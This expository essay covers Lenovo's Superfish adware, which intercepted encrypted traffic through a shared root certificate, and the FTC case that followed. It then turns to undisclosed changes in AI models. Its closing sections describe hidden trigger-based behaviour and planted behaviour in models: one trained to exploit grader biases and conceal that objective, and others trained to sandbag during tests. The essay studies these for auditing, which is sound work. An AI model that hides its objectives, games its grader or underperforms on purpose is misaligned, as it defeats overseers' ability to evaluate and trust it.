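The first time an owner visited a shopping website, a pop-up appeared with wording that Lenovo had helped write. It said that the browser was "enabled with VisualDiscovery" and that the program would help the owner find similar products at the best prices. Neither the pop-up nor the privacy policy and license agreement it linked to mentioned that the program would intercept all web traffic or report browsing to Superfish. VisualDiscovery was already running by then, whereas Sony BMG had at least shown its license agreement before XCP was installed, and a buyer who declined it got no software.

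The pop-up had a small opt-out link at the bottom. Closing the window with the "x" or clicking anywhere else on the screen opted the owner in. People usually close a pop-up to reject what it offers, so many owners probably agreed to the program when they meant to refuse it.

Opting out stopped the ads, but VisualDiscovery continued to intercept traffic to every website, including encrypted ones. Someone who found and clicked the opt-out link would have seen the ads disappear and had good reason to think the program was off.

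VisualDiscovery was easier to find than XCP because it had no rootkit and appeared in Add or Remove Programs, where the owner could uninstall it. But it started automatically and ran constantly without showing an icon on the desktop or among the icons for running programs, and it wasn't listed in Windows' "All Programs" menu, so an owner had to suspect that something was there to find it.

Uninstalling the program the usual way in Windows stopped the interception and the faulty certificate check but left Superfish's root certificate behind. An attacker with Superfish's private key could therefore still forge certificates that the browser would accept.

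One customer who became suspicious called Lenovo's phone support twice. According to a forum post that Dunn quotes, the staff insisted both times that Superfish was malicious and that Lenovo had not installed it. They offered to remove it for $120 or sell the customer a monthly support plan. The customer replied that the program had the same installation date as the rest of Lenovo's software. This is one person's account, but it suggests that Lenovo had not told its support staff about the program.

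### The first complaints and a second version

The buyers alleged that Lenovo received complaints almost as soon as it began shipping the laptops. VisualDiscovery made many websites load slowly or incorrectly, and some did not load at all. One owner could not log in to an employer's private network because the network didn't recognize Superfish's certificate. According to the FTC, the program slowed uploads by about 125 percent and downloads by almost 25 percent in Superfish's own test. A speed cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the upload figure probably means uploads took 2.25 times as long.

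In September 2014, five months before the public was warned, a security researcher told Lenovo about problems with the way VisualDiscovery handled encrypted websites. According to the buyers, an IT manager at a major bank made a similar complaint in the middle of that month, having recognized the false root certificate and called the result a man-in-the-middle attack. The two accounts may concern the same person.

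Lenovo responded with a second version of VisualDiscovery, which ignored encrypted websites and had no root certificate. The FTC says Lenovo began installing this version in December, while the buyers say November. But Lenovo did not update the laptops it had already sold, and it continued to ship others with the original version. More than half of the US buyers got the original.

Lenovo also said it had told Superfish to use its servers to turn off the handling of encrypted sites. In January 2015, after more complaints, it ordered Superfish to shut down the server connections and stopped installing the program on new machines. None of these steps removed the root certificate from laptops that already had it.

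They also did not reliably stop the interception. On February 18, Chris Palmer, a security researcher at Google, reported on Twitter that he had bought a Lenovo Yoga 2 to investigate other people's accounts of strange certificates. A month after the servers were supposed to have made the program inactive, his laptop showed a certificate for Bank of America's website that Superfish had signed.

### Lenovo's replies and the removal tool

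In its first public statement, Lenovo said it had stopped installing the program in January because users had not liked it. It added that it had "thoroughly investigated this technology" and found no evidence "to substantiate security concerns." MSPoweruser's *Lenovo Releases Official Statement On Superfish Issue* reproduces the text. Techdirt (2015) reported that Lenovo removed the sentence about security within hours. That claim is hard to reconcile with the September report, or with Lenovo having since ordered a version without the root certificate.

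Lenovo's chief technology officer, Peter Hortensius, then told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not done enough checking. In the same interview he called the researchers' concerns "theoretical," which Techdirt's *Lenovo CTO Claims Concerns Over Superfish Are Simply 'Theoretical'* (2015) took as denial. Graham had already published the password. Two days later, after Hortensius had told PCWorld that "we messed up," Graham presented his hotspot as proof that the attack was practical.

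Superfish insisted that its software was safe and that a third party had introduced the problem by accident, according to The Next Web's *US government urges Lenovo users to remove Superfish* (2015). Komodia blamed companies like Superfish. Rogers and Valsorda found this implausible because they had counted 14 products based on Komodia's tool, and all 14 companies would have had to make the same mistake independently.

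On February 20 US-CERT, the federal team that issues computer security warnings, advised owners to remove the program. Its first notice, *Lenovo “Superfish” Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing* (2015), wrongly dated the preinstallation to "as early as 2010." The corrected version, now published as CISA's *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, gives September 2014 and also warns owners about the leftover root certificate.

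Lenovo released an automatic removal tool late that day, after the government's warning (The Register, 2015). The tool removed both the program and the certificate. Lenovo published the tool's source code so that outside experts could examine and improve it, according to Tom's Guide's *Lenovo Releases Superfish Removal Tool*. This made it easier for others to catch mistakes like those in Sony BMG's first uninstallers, which had opened new security holes.

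Lenovo's security advisory, *SuperFish Vulnerability* (2015), rated the severity "High" and eventually listed just over 50 affected models. All were consumer laptops, and none were ThinkPads. Lenovo later offered owners a free six-month subscription to security software.

In *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks on Lenovo Computers*, Schneier (2015) wrote that Lenovo had "completely misunderstood the problem" when it turned Superfish off. The certificate and its key were still on people's laptops.

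Most antivirus companies updated their products to remove VisualDiscovery, according to letters the FTC (2017) sent to members of the public. Superfish's warning to Lenovo had proved right. The updates reached owners who had not followed the news, but some stores were still selling laptops with the original version in June 2015.

### Other programs with the same weaknesses

The CERT Coordination Center found Komodia's tool in products from several other companies. These products included parental control programs, such as Qustodio, and Lavasoft's Ad-Aware Web Companion, which used the tool to scan encrypted traffic for malicious content. Customers had usually installed the products themselves, often to make a computer safer. Each product had its own private key, but Rogers and Valsorda found that the password for the keys was always "komodia". Some of the products also included rootkits.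 Komodia later fixed its tool, but customers remained at risk until each company updated its software.

A program called PrivDog intercepted encrypted traffic to replace ads on web pages with others from what it called a trusted source. It avoided Superfish's shared key by creating a different root certificate on each computer. But it did not check websites' certificates, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Adtrustmedia PrivDog fails to validate SSL certificates* (2015). An attacker could therefore present any forged certificate, and PrivDog would sign a copy that the browser trusted.

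EFF had collected over 17,000 certificates from PrivDog users and could not tell whether any came from an attack. It concluded that software companies should not intercept customers' encrypted traffic, because checking certificates correctly is difficult. It also advised people to reinstall the operating system on every new computer. Doing so would have removed VisualDiscovery, but it is a lot to ask of an ordinary buyer.

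A similar problem, this time without adware, was discovered on Dell computers in November 2015. A support program, Dell Foundation Services, had installed a root certificate called eDellRoot together with its private key. Duo Security's *Dude, You Got Dell'd* traced the certificate to a plugin in a version of the program from that August. The plugin copied the certificate from its own files, so every computer with that version received the same one. Anyone who extracted the key could impersonate websites to Dell's customers, as Graham had done to Lenovo's.

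On the day it learned of the flaw, Dell acknowledged that eDellRoot had "unintentionally introduced a security vulnerability" and expressed deep regret. It said the certificate was "not malware or adware" and was meant to help its online support staff identify a customer's computer model. This purpose was more sympathetic than selling ads, but an attacker with the key could exploit the certificate regardless of why Dell had installed it. The CERT Coordination Center (2015) gave eDellRoot a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Komodia's tool.

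A second Dell program, Dell System Detect, installed another root certificate with its private key, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Dell System Detect installs root certificate and private key (DSDTestProvider)* (2015).

Like XCP, eDellRoot was frustrating to remove by hand. A component of Dell's software put the certificate back, so owners had to delete that component too or use a removal tool from Dell. Microsoft then added eDellRoot to a list of certificates that Windows should not trust. Most Windows computers received the update automatically, which protected even owners who had never heard of the certificate.

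## The Lenovo cases and the dispute over silence as deception

The FTC announced its settlement with Lenovo on September 5, 2017, two and a half years after researchers exposed Superfish. The complaint names only Lenovo's US subsidiary, not Superfish or Komodia. The agency then had two commissioners, Acting Chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and Terrell McSweeny. Both voted for the complaint and the settlement, but in separate statements they disagreed about when a seller's silence is deceptive.

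### The three counts

The FTC charged Lenovo with one deceptive practice and two unfair ones:

| Count | Practice | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|
| One (deception) | Promoting VisualDiscovery without disclosing that it intercepted traffic and sent browsing data to Superfish | None required |
| Two (unfairness) | Preinstalling the program without adequate notice or informed consent | Slow, faulty or blocked websites |
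| Three (unfairness) | Failing to assess and address the security risks of preinstalled third-party software | Exposure to attackers, as well as the harm in Count Two |

Count One depends on the pop-up that promoted VisualDiscovery as a shopping aid. The FTC treated the pop-up as a half-truth because Lenovo left out the interception and data collection. The agency also alleged that Lenovo disclosed nothing before the sale, but it was the pop-up's claim that made Lenovo's silence misleading.

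Count Two alleges that the same conduct was an unfair practice, so the FTC had to allege substantial injury. It cited the paragraphs on the program's interference with browsing, not the allegations about security flaws or bank fraud. The FTC was therefore willing to call that interference alone a substantial injury.

Count Three concerns the security flaws. A clear notice and a real choice would have largely addressed Counts One and Two, but Count Three does not mention notice or consent. Lenovo had never looked for the flaws, so it could not have warned buyers about them.

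### What changed between 2007 and 2017

In 2007 the FTC refused to make Sony BMG test its software because it had not charged the company with unfairly failing to test. Count Three makes that kind of failure the violation. According to the FTC, Lenovo:

- had no written security standards for third-party software on its laptops
- did not adequately assess the risks of such software before installing it
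- did not ask about Superfish's security practices, or about Komodia's tool after Superfish's warning
- did not require Superfish by contract to take reasonable security measures
- did not reasonably test or audit VisualDiscovery
- did not adequately train the employees who tested third-party software

In the Sony BMG case, the FTC treated the security holes as harm caused by installing software without proper notice. Count Three applies even if a company is open about what it installs. Sony BMG might have faced a similar charge over MediaMax 5.0, whose faulty file permissions were the sort of mistake security reviewers look for. The charge would fit XCP's cloak less well, because First 4 Internet built it on purpose.

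The FTC said in a blog post that sellers are ultimately responsible for the security of their products, even if a vendor wrote the software. It advised other companies to put security requirements in their contracts, and to either test the software themselves or demand solid documentation of the vendor's tests. The FTC added that the order bound only Lenovo, but the law firm WSGR told its readers that the FTC now expected hardware makers to evaluate the third-party software they preinstall.

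It is less clear how much evaluation the law requires. The FTC alleged that Lenovo had done almost none, so the agency did not have to say how much would have been enough. A company that commissioned a competent review and still missed a flaw would have a better defense, because the charge is failing to take reasonable measures.

### The tractor case

Both commissioners based their arguments about silence on the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984). Unlike the Sony BMG and Lenovo orders, this was a decision in a contested case, which the Commission decided on appeal after 34 days of hearings before an administrative law judge.

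International Harvester made gasoline tractors with the fuel tank just above and behind the engine, whose heat could build up pressure in the tank. If the driver then loosened the cap, hot gasoline could shoot up to 20 feet into the air and catch fire. The record contained more than 90 incidents of this "fuel geysering". Twelve people suffered significant burns, and one of them died. The company started receiving reports in 1955 but did not effectively warn its customers until 1980.

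The administrative law judge had found the company's silence both deceptive and unfair. The commissioners agreed only that it was unfair. To explain why, they distinguished three situations:

- **Half-truths.** One company advertised the tonic Geritol as a remedy for tiredness without disclosing that most tiredness has causes the product does not treat.
- **Silence that implies fitness for use.** Offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its intended use and free of gross safety hazards. A dealer who sells an ordinary-looking car that cannot go faster than 35 miles per hour must disclose this, because buyers assume that any car can reach highway speed.
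- **Pure omissions.** Buyers hold a mistaken belief about a subject on which the seller has said and implied nothing.

The commissioners decided that pure omissions are not deceptive, for two reasons. First, buyers can be wrong about almost anything, and some may care about details such as the sodium in canned beans or the canner's policy on trade with Chile. A seller who had to correct every possible mistake would fill its advertisements with disclaimers. Second, a pure omission is often not deliberate. The FTC normally assumes that stopping a deception helps consumers, because the seller chose to make a false claim and presumably expected to gain from it. If the seller never addressed the subject, the agency cannot assume that forcing it to speak would do more good than harm.

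A pure omission can still be unfair, but only if it meets the full unfairness test, which includes weighing the injury against the cost of disclosure.

The commissioners concluded that International Harvester's tractors were fit for use. The company had made about 1.3 million of them since 1939, so the twelve known burn cases amounted to less than one per 100,000 tractors. Selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe. That implication was true, so the company's silence about fuel geysering was a pure omission.

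The company's silence was unfair, however, because the injuries were severe and a warning would have cost little by comparison. Its eventual warning campaign, which included letters to some 630,000 customers, cost about $2.8 million. Drivers could have avoided the danger by leaving the cap closed on a hot engine, and some of the manuals told them to, but the manuals did not explain what could happen. One farmer testified that he had opened the cap "many, many" times without trouble. The commissioners decided that people cannot reasonably avoid a risk if they know the rule but not the reason for it. They issued no order, since the company had already warned its customers and stopped making gasoline tractors.

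### An objection that suits security flaws

Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that International Harvester had acted unfairly but thought it had also been deceptive. She argued that buyers normally assume a product is safe, and that a seller who knows of a hidden danger misleads them by keeping quiet.

Bailey particularly objected to using the accident rate to decide whether the silence was misleading. If ten times as many farmers had suffered burns, the rate would still have been only about 0.01 percent, and the majority might still have found no deception. She preferred to ask whether the company could foresee the danger when it sold the tractor. She also worried that the FTC usually brought unfairness cases over harm that had already happened, whereas it could stop a deception before anyone was hurt.

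The majority answered that forty years of accident records were the best available measure of the risk, and that it would use the most reliable indirect evidence for a product without such records (FTC, 1984).

Bailey's objection is stronger for software than for tractors. A tractor's accident rate is fairly stable, but a security flaw can go unused for months and then become dangerous to every owner once someone publishes it. A count of known attacks on February 18, 2015, would have made VisualDiscovery look safe, but the next day anyone could read the password to its private key. The majority's rule can still work for software if the FTC considers how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw instead of counting past victims, as it roughly did in its complaint against Lenovo.

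### McSweeny's case for a broader charge

McSweeny supported Count One but wanted it to cover more. She pointed out that VisualDiscovery put pop-up ads on shopping websites and slowed the owner's browsing, and that Lenovo had disclosed neither. She called these omissions deceptive, according to extracts from her statement in WRAL TechWire.

McSweeny argued that the program changed "the very Internet experience for which most consumers buy a computer" (quoted in WSGR Data Advisor, 2017). This was an argument about fitness for use. *International Harvester* refers to ordinary expectations about the "irreducible minimum performance standards" of a class of goods, and McSweeny believed that a laptop with hidden ads and slower browsing fell below those standards. JD Supra (2017) also reports that she considered browsing speed essential to what consumers expect.

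McSweeny added that the pop-up made matters worse. It did not explain that the program would follow owners from one shopping site to the next, and closing the pop-up opted them in.

### Ohlhausen's reply

Ohlhausen (2017), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, warned against applying the rule on omissions too broadly. Different buyers might want an enormous amount of information about any product, she wrote, and requiring sellers to disclose it all would be neither practical nor helpful.

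She agreed that Lenovo should have disclosed the interception, which she considered a gross hazard that made VisualDiscovery unfit for use even as software.

The ads and slow browsing were different, in her view, because a mere annoyance does not make a product unfit. She compared them to an irritatingly loud seatbelt warning in a car, which the dealer does not have to mention because buyers have no particular expectations about the noise and the car still works. She thought Lenovo had disclosed the ads, although it could have done so better. She also thought people expect advertising software to be intrusive, citing the popularity of ad blockers.

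Ohlhausen thought that if the FTC acted against a harmful annoyance, it should use its unfairness power, for which Congress had set a higher standard of proof. She objected to getting around that standard by "restyling an unfair omission as a deceptive omission." Count Two is consistent with her position because it treats the effect on browsing as an injury under the unfairness test.

She acknowledged that the outcome of the Lenovo case did not depend on the disagreement. Only two commissioners were in office, so McSweeny could not outvote her, and Count One covers only the omissions they agreed on.

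### Which product buyers had expectations about

Much of the disagreement arose because McSweeny asked what people expect of a laptop, while Ohlhausen asked what they expect of advertising software. People expect advertising software to show ads, but most buyers would not have imagined that a laptop would add ads to other companies' websites.

McSweeny's choice fits the facts better, because the customers had bought a laptop. They had not chosen VisualDiscovery, and most did not know they had it, so they can hardly have had expectations about it. The evidence about ad blockers shows that people know websites carry ads, but it also suggests that they care enough about ads to want to know whether their laptop will add more.

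Ohlhausen has the better argument about speed. *International Harvester* could use highway speed as a minimum for cars, but there is no similar minimum for browsing. Almost any preinstalled program uses some of a computer's capacity. WSGR Data Advisor notes that a buyer might struggle to find a new computer without such software, and concludes that reasonable consumers should expect it. A rule requiring sellers to disclose every slowdown would be hard to limit. But if the law relies on common practice, companies could weaken its protection by all adopting the same bad habit.

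The FTC could also have treated Lenovo's silence about the ads and the slowdown as a half-truth, without deciding whether the laptop was fit for use. Lenovo had promoted the program as a shopping aid, and an owner might have judged that claim differently after learning that it delayed every page. Ohlhausen noted that Count One is itself a half-truth claim, but she answered McSweeny's argument as McSweeny had framed it.

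### The second version as a test

The two views lead to different conclusions about the December 2014 version of VisualDiscovery, which showed ads but ignored encrypted websites. The FTC did not charge the two versions separately.

On McSweeny's view, silence about the ads would be deceptive in this version too, and the FTC would not have to prove any injury. Her point about speed is harder to apply, because the complaint does not identify which version Superfish used in its speed test.

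On Ohlhausen's view, the main hazard would be gone. Silence about the ads would be at most a pure omission, and the FTC would have to show that the silence was unfair. A small harm to several hundred thousand people can be substantial, but Lenovo could argue that this harm was easy to avoid. An owner who noticed the ads could stop them with the opt-out link or uninstall the program, and this time removing it would not leave a dangerous certificate behind.

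Count Three would also be difficult to apply, because the FTC did not identify a security flaw in the second version. Lenovo would still have failed to review its software, but no injury would have resulted.

The complaint does not specify whether the second version still reported browsing to Superfish. If it did, the pop-up was still a half-truth about data collection, which both commissioners supported charging. In practice, they would therefore differ over a program that is safe, keeps its data on the computer and shows ads that nobody told the buyer about. McSweeny's approach would cover such a program directly, while Ohlhausen's would require evidence of substantial injury.

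### What Lenovo had to do

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2017) prohibits Lenovo from misrepresenting certain features of preinstalled software that injects ads or sends personal information to others. Lenovo must also get the owner's "affirmative express consent" before such software first runs. The owner must take some action to agree, after seeing:

- that the program will show ads, and how often and in what circumstances
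- that it will send personal information to someone else, and what kinds
- what the recipient will share with third parties, who they are and why

These disclosures must be unavoidable and separate from any license agreement or privacy policy. In 2007 the FTC required unavoidable disclosures from Sony BMG but declined to say that they must be separate from the license agreement. Lenovo must also explain how to withdraw consent and provide an effective way to turn off or remove all of the program's operations. VisualDiscovery's opt-out would not meet this requirement because it stopped only the ads.

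The list of required disclosures is surprising in light of the commissioners' dispute. It covers ads, which Ohlhausen had not wanted to include in Count One, but not interception, the main fact that Lenovo had concealed. The order would not require consent for a program that intercepted traffic without showing ads or sending out personal information.

The order's definition of personal information also has a gap. It includes passwords, precise location and the content of communications, but it does not name web addresses, IP addresses or device identifiers, which made up most of what VisualDiscovery sent. Lenovo might have to treat some web addresses as the content of communications, though the order does not say so. VisualDiscovery would still need consent because it injected ads.

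The consent rule also exempts browsers, antivirus programs, parental controls and other security software. Researchers had found Komodia's tool in these kinds of products. For exempt software, the order relies on its other main requirement, that Lenovo maintain a security program.

### The security program and the audits

Lenovo must run a written security program for the software it preinstalls. It has to put employees in charge of the program, identify risks, test its safeguards, choose vendors that can maintain adequate security and require them by contract to protect users' information. These duties closely match the failures listed under Count Three.

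The program covers most consumer applications but not operating systems, device drivers or software for configuring and maintaining a computer. A support tool like the one that installed Dell's eDellRoot certificate might fall under that last exception.

An independent professional must assess the program after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Each assessment must certify that the program is effective enough to give reasonable assurance of security. Lenovo must send the first one to the FTC and provide the later ones within ten days if the agency asks. The order applies only to personal computers for US consumers, so it excludes phones, most tablets and computers sold specifically to customers with more than 1,000 employees.

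The FTC made the order final in December 2017 without changes, so it will last until at least December 2037. In the settlement, Lenovo neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to Martindale's *FTC won't stop Lenovo and others from selling adware-infected hardware*, the company said publicly that it disagreed with them and that it had adopted a policy of preinstalling fewer third-party programs.

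### Why Lenovo may still preinstall adware

The order lets Lenovo preinstall advertising software as long as the owner agrees before it runs. In *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Lenovo Over Adware* (2018), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, criticized this and the lack of a fine. Martindale also reported a concern that Lenovo might make the software a condition of using all of a laptop's features.

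The FTC did not explain the decision in its letters to commenters on the settlement. The most likely reason is that it had not charged Lenovo with showing ads. Counts One and Two concern missing notice and consent, and Count Three concerns poor security reviews. A consent rule and a security program address those charges, and a ban would have gone beyond them. The FTC had declined to ban DRM in the Sony BMG case for a similar reason. Ohlhausen's view that intrusive ads do not make a product unfit would have made a ban even less likely.

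The FTC did not fine Lenovo because it cannot seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, as Ohlhausen told reporters, according to Consumerist's *Lenovo Gets Slap On Wrist From Feds Over Pre-Installed Ad Software* (2017). The agency could seek them if Lenovo later violated the order.

### The states and the laptop buyers

According to Next TV's *Lenovo Settles FTC Pop-Up Ad Software Complaint*, state attorneys general could seek penalties immediately, and Ohlhausen pointed out that they had. Lenovo paid $3.5 million to settle with 32 states. WRAL TechWire described the payment as a fine agreed with the FTC, but the money went to the states.

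The payment equals about $4.67 for each of the 750,000 US buyers, compared with about 34 cents per disc in Sony BMG's state settlements. It was also at least 14 times what Superfish had paid Lenovo. The states also obtained rules for future conduct similar to those in the FTC's order. The Idaho Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2017), for example, requires the same kind of affirmative consent.

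None of this compensated the buyers. When some asked the FTC for money or wanted to join a lawsuit, the agency replied that its settlement was not a consumer class action. Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5, so the buyers had to rely on other laws. They accused Lenovo and Superfish of violating federal computer fraud, racketeering and consumer protection laws, as well as the laws of California, New York and Ohio, according to Saveri Law Firm, which represented them.

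The case went further than any of the Sony BMG lawsuits. In 2016 the federal court in Northern California dismissed some of the claims against Lenovo, allowed others to proceed and certified a class. None of this established that Lenovo had broken the law. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. When certifying a class, a judge finds that the buyers' claims have enough in common to be decided together in one case.

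The parties settled for $8.3 million, and the court approved the agreement in 2019, four years after the first reports about Superfish. Divided among all 750,000 buyers, that would be about $11 each before legal fees. There was no trial, so the court never decided whether Lenovo's silence was illegal.

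## Undisclosed changes in official AI model releases

Sony BMG and Lenovo each put a program on customers' computers, where Russinovich, Graham and others could eventually analyze it. Chatbot users receive only the chatbot's answers, so an AI developer can change its product in places they never see. The developer can train the weights further, edit the system prompt that accompanies each message, or send some messages to a different model.

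In 2025 and 2026, Meta, Cursor, OpenAI and xAI all faced complaints about changing a model, or how they served it, without telling users. The companies withheld different amounts of information, and whether any of them broke the law is a separate question.

### The version of Llama 4 that earned the score

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said in a launch statement that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, according to a copy of the statement on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. LMArena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Developers care about its rankings because customers use them to choose a model.

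The version with that score was not the one Meta had released. Meta acknowledged in fine print that the version it gave LMArena was "optimized for conversationality," according to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, which credits TechCrunch with reporting it first. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had correctly labeled its entry "Experimental." But people could not tell from that label that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

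LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model it had ranked was a customized version (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, changed its rules and added the public version to its rankings, where it placed below several older models, including GPT-4o. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants." This statement does not explain why Meta used the customized version's score to promote the public version.

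### The base model that Cursor left out

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a model for that editor, and presented it as its own new model. Cursor had built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The launch materials did not name Kimi or any other outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

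Cursor's executives then acknowledged the base model, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss." Lee Robinson, a vice president, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model. Moonshot supported this account and said Cursor had used Kimi through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

Moonshot therefore had no complaint, but Cursor's customers still had reasons to want to know which base model it had used. Some companies restrict the use of Chinese models, and customers who know the base model can look up its reported problems. Robinson's figure isn't enough to show whether those problems remain, because a model can keep behaviors from its base through a lot of further training. Composer 2.5, the next version, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model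 to Its Agent*.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In late September 2025, some paying ChatGPT customers noticed that OpenAI was sending certain messages to a different model from the one they had selected. A user called lex-au dates the discovery to September 27 in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Someone posted on X that ChatGPT's telemetry, the technical data it reports about its operation, showed messages going to an undocumented model named "gpt-5-chat-safety."

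OpenAI had announced part of this in a September 2 blog post, which described routing conversations to another model in moments of "acute distress." The day after the discovery, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a system for "sensitive and emotional topics." The AI news site The Decoder noted that this category was broader than the one in the blog post. Turley said the system switched models for one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

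Customers could not turn the routing off, and one complained of "silent overrides," according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI meant the routing to protect people, and a company might reasonably not want to tell a distressed person that it has changed the model. But OpenAI could have told all its customers in advance which topics would trigger a switch. Like the details of Superfish's certificate, Turley's offer helped only people who already suspected something, and they would have had to ask again after every message.

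### Grok's system prompt

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. It did so even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok's replies on X were public, so thousands of people could see that something was wrong.

xAI explained that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI reversed it and promised to publish all of Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as reported in BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI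 was manipulated*. It had also blamed an incident in February on an unauthorized change, according to The Decoder (2025).

If xAI's account is right, the company did not know about the change at first. That affects who was to blame, but users still got the altered chatbot through the official product. They noticed the change because the instruction worked so badly. If Grok had mentioned the subject only when someone asked about South Africa, people might have taken the answer for the model's normal response.

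Two months later Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI removed a directive from Grok's system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and that the changes seemed to have encouraged toxic content. Outsiders can check a published prompt for suspicious instructions, but they may not be able to predict how a model will respond to an innocent-looking one.

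### What Perplexity disclosed about R1 1776

Perplexity, an AI search company, also changed another developer's model and released it under a new name. It began the model's public description, *R1 1776*, by stating that this was DeepSeek-R1, which Perplexity had trained further "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship." It also described its test of the change, in which human reviewers and AI models judged the model's answers on more than 1,000 examples covering sensitive subjects.

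Perplexity disclosed the base model, what it changed and why, so users can ask both models the same questions and judge for themselves whether the result is "unbiased," as Perplexity claims. A similar statement about Kimi would have been sufficient disclosure from Cursor.

### DeepSeek's code on politically sensitive prompts

The US security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned certain subjects, a problem that would be less obvious than censorship. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the results.

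The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. A version could include details irrelevant to the task, such as that the code was for a bank or for an organization based in Taiwan. They ran every combination five times, for 30,250 responses per model, and used another AI model to score each response for security flaws. Checked against a person's scores for a sample of 85 responses, the AI judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

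DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added subject, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%." Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

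The evidence for any single phrase is modest. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With 120 altered prompts, about six would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the effect was strongest for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The judge's mistakes are also unlikely to explain the pattern, since random errors would affect all the prompts equally.

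These findings do not show that DeepSeek intended the model to write insecure code, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained it to do so. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values," and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, which might make it behave badly in general when it encounters them. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow behavior changes a model's behavior in unrelated areas. One of CrowdStrike's examples supports an accidental cause, because the code in it was not valid and a saboteur would presumably want code that ran.

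The model's refusals look more deliberate than its insecure code, but users can see when it refuses. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning. If DeepSeek didn't know about the insecure code, the problem resembles MediaMax's faulty file permissions more than XCP's rootkit.

CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Behavior can therefore pass from one model to another, which is a good reason for publishers to name the models they build on.

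### Why hidden behavior is harder to find than a hidden file

CrowdStrike found the effect because it guessed which subjects to try. Russinovich could expose whatever XCP had hidden without guessing, by comparing two lists of files. He found separate files, which he could take apart one by one.

A model's weights file contains billions of numbers, and the same numbers can produce both ordinary answers and a hidden behavior. Even someone with the complete file cannot tell from it what the model will do, so the usual way to find out is to enter a prompt and look at the response.

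Testing works poorly if the behavior depends on a trigger, a word or circumstance that switches it on. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need almost four years to try them all. A trigger can also be a broader circumstance, such as where the user works. Testers are more likely to hit that kind by chance, but they may not think to vary it.

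*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares two models to find features, or patterns of internal activity linked to a concept, that one has and the other lacks. The researchers did not have to specify what they were looking for. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3. Both corresponded to measurable differences in the models' answers. The method may miss hidden behavior that both models share, and it cannot determine whether a publisher added a feature on purpose.

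### Audits of models with planted behavior

Researchers test auditors by planting a behavior in a model and asking them to find it. In the first well-known test, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective. But they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Developers seldom publish their training data, so ordinary users are at least as badly placed as the team that failed.

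The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with two other organizations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models. A "red team" had trained two of them to hide their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. The red team also gave the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

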